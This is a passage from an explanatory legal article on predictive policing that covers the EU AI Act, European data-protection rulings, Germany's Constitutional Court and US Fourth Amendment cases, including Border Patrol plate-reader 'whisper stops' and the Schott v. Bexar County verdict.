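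Some of the American lists might still have escaped the ban. Pasco County's staff wrote the points formula themselves, and the Act does not treat software that only carries out rules written by people as an AI system. Chicago's first model predicted who would be murdered, and the Act classes forecasts about victims as "high-risk", which means regulated but lawful. Durham's custody tool is a harder case because it predicted future crimes from a profile, and the exception covers only involvement in a crime that has already happened. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending, or past criminal behaviour, so the legislators evidently expected some of them to stay in use. That argument for treating Durham's tool as high-risk seems stronger, though a court would have to settle the question.

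Place-based prediction falls outside the ban. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to prohibit predictive policing based on location too, but the final text left that out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a forecast about an area does not, in principle, assess any individual, but a system that used the area to raise a resident's own score would. The police section of the high-risk list covers only forecasts about people, so a map like PredPol's or the Dutch police's CAS would probably escape the oversight duties as well. The Act regulates AI systems, whereas the staff who attached suspects' names and photographs to the forecasts at a Dutch station did so by hand.

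A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public authorities, so a police force may face no fine.

### Oversight duties that have yet to start

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the police force using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

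Authority is the most useful item on that list. Pasco deputies could see that a teenager was staying out of trouble, but they had no power to stop the visits. It is much easier for a force to document that it has trained its staff and given them the power to disagree than to show that they catch errors. Spain's experience and the experiments with police officers give good reason to doubt that they will. The Act does not specify what share of wrong forecasts an overseer must catch.

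High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which the police force has to store for at least six months. The logs could help someone who complains promptly, but court cases often take years, and the logs may be deleted before then. People affected by a decision have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in it, though other laws may restrict that right. Police must register their high-risk systems in a section of an EU database that is closed to the public.

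None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Act as originally passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance. The ban and its exception are already in force, so a system can avoid the ban because it supports a human assessment, even though the Act's rules for making that assessment effective do not yet apply.

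### When a score is the decision

Data-protection law fills part of the gap. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police in the EU handle personal data, and national parliaments had to write it into their own law. Article 11 requires them to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if the decision has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. A country may pass a law allowing such decisions, but the law must include safeguards, at least the right to have a person at the authority intervene. Article 11 also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or health.

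A police force could try to avoid Article 11 by having an officer approve every result. European data-protection authorities have said that a token gesture isn't enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain wrote the rule into its own law before leaving the EU. Its Parliament revised the rule in 2025, and it now depends on whether the decision had "meaningful human involvement".

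In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed off one version of this escape in a case about credit. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It explained the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

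That ruling does not bind police directly. It interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover police work on crime, and it concerned a score that one private company sold to another to help it decide on a contract. But Article 11 uses much the same words as the rule the Court interpreted, so a judge could reasonably apply the same reasoning to police.

If one did, a "high" forecast in Durham would probably count as the decision, whatever discretion the officer had on paper, because it ruled the suspect out of the rehabilitation programme. In Spain, officers can't lower VioGén's risk level, so the formula in effect sets the minimum level of monitoring, even when it rates a man's case too high. The reasoning wouldn't help residents of a patrol box, because the forecast doesn't score them individually.

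The Court went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which did concern crime. Under EU law, airlines send passengers' data to the authorities, who check it against criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court noted that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be wrong matches. It required a person to review every match under clear rules, and ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human review. A court hearing a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at stake. The ruling is a better precedent for police forecasts than SCHUFA, although it covers only passenger data.

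A European court therefore has some ways to find out that a forecast played a part. The Law Enforcement Directive also requires police to log who looked up a person's data, when and why. Such a log could show that an officer opened a score at 2.05 and ordered a search at 2.10, but not whether the officer would have ordered the search anyway. The person may never know to ask, because police can withhold information that would harm an investigation. When police do withhold it, the person can have the data-protection authority check on their behalf.

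### A German ruling on the search itself

In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police run automated analysis across their databases. The court did not need to know what any officer had decided in order to rule on them. Hesse was already using a platform built on software from Palantir, the American company that also supplied the Los Angeles police, but Hamburg had not yet started automated analysis.

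The court found that both laws violated the right to control one's own personal data. Police had collected the data for particular purposes and were using it for others. The analysis was itself also an intrusion, because combining old records can produce new knowledge about a person. The records covered people who had only been witnesses or victims, as Pasco's did.

The limits required depend on what data the police use and what the software does with them. The court treated software that assesses how dangerous people are as a more serious intrusion than a simple search for matching records, and warned that errors in self-learning systems could be hard to trace. For a serious intrusion, police need facts that point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. The Hamburg and Hesse laws required much less and put few limits on the data or the methods. The court struck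 down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 so that the state could rewrite it.

The restrictions apply when police run the analysis, before anyone acts on the result, so the people who brought the case did not have to show that an algorithm had led an officer to their door. The restrictions still depend on police honestly recording why they ran the analysis, but nobody has to prove what an officer was thinking, which is almost impossible. The court did not forbid the software, and a state can keep using it if it writes a narrow enough law.

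### Grounds and motives in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly stop a person if they have reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that would lead a reasonable officer to suspect that person of a crime. This standard requires more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for an arrest, and the Supreme Court has never attached a percentage to it.

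A profile can help supply those facts. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents stopped a man who had paid for his air tickets from a roll of $20 bills and spent about 20 hours flying from Honolulu to Miami and back for a 48-hour stay. He was also nervous, had checked no luggage and seemed to be travelling under a false name. He argued that the agents had merely matched him to a profile of a drug courier. The Court upheld the stop, reasoning that appearing in a profile did not make the facts less suspicious. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a computer's forecast, but would have to show a judge the facts behind the forecast. An officer may act on another agency's tip, but if the tip is the only ground for the stop, that agency must have had reasonable suspicion itself.

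An officer who has probable cause to believe that a driver has broken a traffic rule needs no other grounds to stop the car. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes drug officers in Washington stopped a truck for minor traffic violations and found crack cocaine. The defendants argued that the violations were an excuse for the stop. The Court held unanimously that the officers' motives did not matter under the Fourth Amendment, because the officers had probable cause to believe the driver had committed the violations. It left claims of racial targeting to the Equal Protection Clause, under which they are hard to prove.

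An officer who stops a driver because of a forecast has a good reason to leave the forecast out of the stated grounds for the stop. If the officer cites it, a judge will want to know how reliable it is, whereas if the officer cites an obscured number plate, prosecutors need only defend what the officer saw. Still, under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police can't extend a traffic stop beyond the time it needs in order to wait for a drug dog, unless they have reasonable suspicion of something else.

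Judges argued about predictive policing in *United States v. Curry* (2020). Officers were patrolling a housing project in Richmond, Virginia, after several recent shootings when they heard gunfire. They reached the scene within a minute, found several men walking there, shone torches at them and told them to lift their shirts. One of the men, Billy Curry, had a gun. The federal appeals court for the region, with all its judges sitting, ruled that the stop was unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular. The majority rejected the argument that the emergency justified the stop anyway.

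In dissent, Judge Wilkinson praised the use of data to put officers where violence was likely, and feared that the ruling would discourage it. He argued that people with money could move away or hire guards, while people in places like this one would lose protection. Judge Thacker answered that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that police who rely on data shaped by biased policing will return to the same communities. Chief Judge Gregory objected to the idea that residents must accept weaker rights in return for safety.

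These remarks are not binding, because the outcome of the case did not depend on any program's forecast. But the result suggests that police can use a forecast to decide which streets to patrol, though not as grounds for suspecting whoever is walking there. Combined with a person's behaviour, a forecast might still help justify a stop. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that unprovoked flight from police in an area known for heavy drug trafficking can justify one. If police used a forecast to show that an area was dangerous, the defence could at least ask to see the forecast map.

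### Drivers picked out by the Border Patrol

The US Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), has made full use of the rule on motives. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, reported for the Associated Press that the agency collects number plate scans from cameras across much of the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then tip off local police, who look for a traffic offence. Officers call the resulting stops "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported in September 2026 that some Border Patrol units also analyse people's finances.

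Official records support the main outline. CBP told Congress that its plate-reader system helped in "identifying travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". Chat logs that Tau and Burke obtained show agents and Texas deputies trading tips about drivers who had done little more than make a quick trip to the border region and back. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Police and court records show that the Border Patrol had asked for the stop. A search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimated spending $20,000 on lawyers.

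The financial programme came to light through Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped in May 2026, officially for a partly obstructed number plate. Olson obtained a government document written by a Border Patrol agent on a "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team". The agent had checked Olson's criminal history and passed on information "suggesting financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. Police found cannabis in the car, which Olson was taking home to Wisconsin after working at a licensed cannabis farm in California. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute.

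Other claims rest on weaker evidence. Former officials, speaking anonymously, told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the plate readers out of police reports and court papers, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details. In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox said that CBP probably had no warrant for Olson's financial data, but this was an inference, as CBP wouldn't answer the question. CBP may not have needed a warrant, because a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, cited in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, found that people have a reduced claim to privacy in records held by their bank. *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the campaign group EPIC, nevertheless argues that CBP's refusal to say how it got the records raises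 the possibility that it broke privacy laws.

It is also unclear how much of the selection software does. Former officials said that the algorithm flags unusual journeys for a person to inspect, but Tau and Burke could not find out how it defines "unusual". In Olson's case, the document describes an agent looking through databases, which may have involved no statistical forecast. A person with a lot of data and a theory about drug dealers could have done the same work, even though the unit has "predictive" in its name.

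CBP replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the law. It told 404 Media that its efforts complied with privacy protections and oversight requirements, and that disclosing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents. The concern about disclosure is reasonable up to a point, since smugglers who knew which routes looked suspicious would avoid them. But it doesn't explain why a judge couldn't see the criteria in private.

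Outsiders cannot tell how often the tips are right. One former agent claimed that 85 per cent of his tips led to contraband, while a former official in another sector knew of no successful stop based solely on plate patterns. Even a pattern that catches most smugglers could be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose 10,000 drivers make a quick trip to the border region and 20 of them are smuggling. If a pattern flags 18 of the 20 and only 2 per cent of everyone else, about 200 of the 218 flagged drivers, or more than nine in ten, would not be smuggling.

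### How one court found out

In March 2022, Alek Schott was driving home to Houston from a work trip near the border when Joel Babb, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy, pulled him over near San Antonio for supposedly drifting across the line at the edge of the road. Babb questioned him and asked to search his pickup, and Schott refused. A drug dog then alerted. *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, a page by Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, says that the dog's handler had signalled to it just before. Deputies searched the truck and found nothing. Babb told Schott that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". His offhand remark was about his searches in general, so it is poor evidence on the tips, but it gives little support to the idea that 85 per cent of them succeed.

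Schott sued in June 2023. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) alleged that the county had a policy of using traffic stops to search people whom deputies had no reason to suspect. One of Schott's lawyers told Tau and Burke that the legal team had taken the case as a clear example of an unlawful stop and then found "something much larger".

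The lawyers found a WhatsApp group in which federal agents and local officers shared tips. Babb had deleted the chat from his phone, but the lawyers recovered some of the messages. He testified that the tip came from a man he knew only as "Kiki", according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. The tip described a "one-day turnaround", as STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026) reported, and mentioned that Schott had dropped a woman off at a hotel. The woman was a business contact. Babb also explained that he wrote up such stops using the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge", which acknowledged a tip but gave little detail about it. A judge reading one of his reports would have had to know what the phrase meant before thinking to ask about a forecast.

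In late September 2026 a federal jury found that the county violated Schott's rights by stopping him, prolonging the stop and searching the truck. It awarded him the $76 he had asked for, a dollar for each minute, as Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026) reported. The jury also had to find that a county policy or custom caused the violations, so the verdict concerned more than one deputy's conduct. The county plans to contest the verdict and may appeal, while Schott's lawyers want the judge to order an end to such stops.

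The jury did not rule on the cameras or the tip, so the Cato Institute's *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* overstates the verdict when it describes it as a finding that the county ran an unconstitutional mass-surveillance regime. Schott won largely because his dashboard camera showed the truck staying in its lane. Without that footage, the jury would have had to weigh his word against a deputy's. If the truck had drifted over the line, Babb would have had a lawful ground for the stop, and the jury could have ruled only on the delay and the search.

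Few drivers can do this. Someone whom police release with a warning has little reason to suspect that a forecast led to the stop, and it took Schott more than four years to get a verdict. Judges mostly see stops in which police found something, because those drivers face charges and ask the court to throw out the evidence. Judges may therefore overestimate how well the forecasts work.

Andrew Ferguson told Tau and Burke that courts were starting to recognise that surveillance of everyone, everywhere, might be unconstitutional. If that view prevailed, American judges could examine the tracking as well as the stop, as the German court did. At present, a court may consider the forecast irrelevant even if it knows about it. Olson can show in the agency's own words why police were looking for him, but if his plate was obstructed, the stop was probably lawful under *Whren*.

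Some states give drivers more protection. Washington's Supreme Court held in *State v. Ladson* (1999) that the state constitution forbids using a traffic offence as a pretext for a stop, so judges there ask why the officer made it. Later rulings allow a stop with mixed motives if the officer independently decided that the traffic offence was worth dealing with. The unit that flagged Olson belongs to the Border Patrol's Spokane sector, headquartered in Washington. If it had sent the same tip to a trooper in that state, the agent's document could have decided the case.
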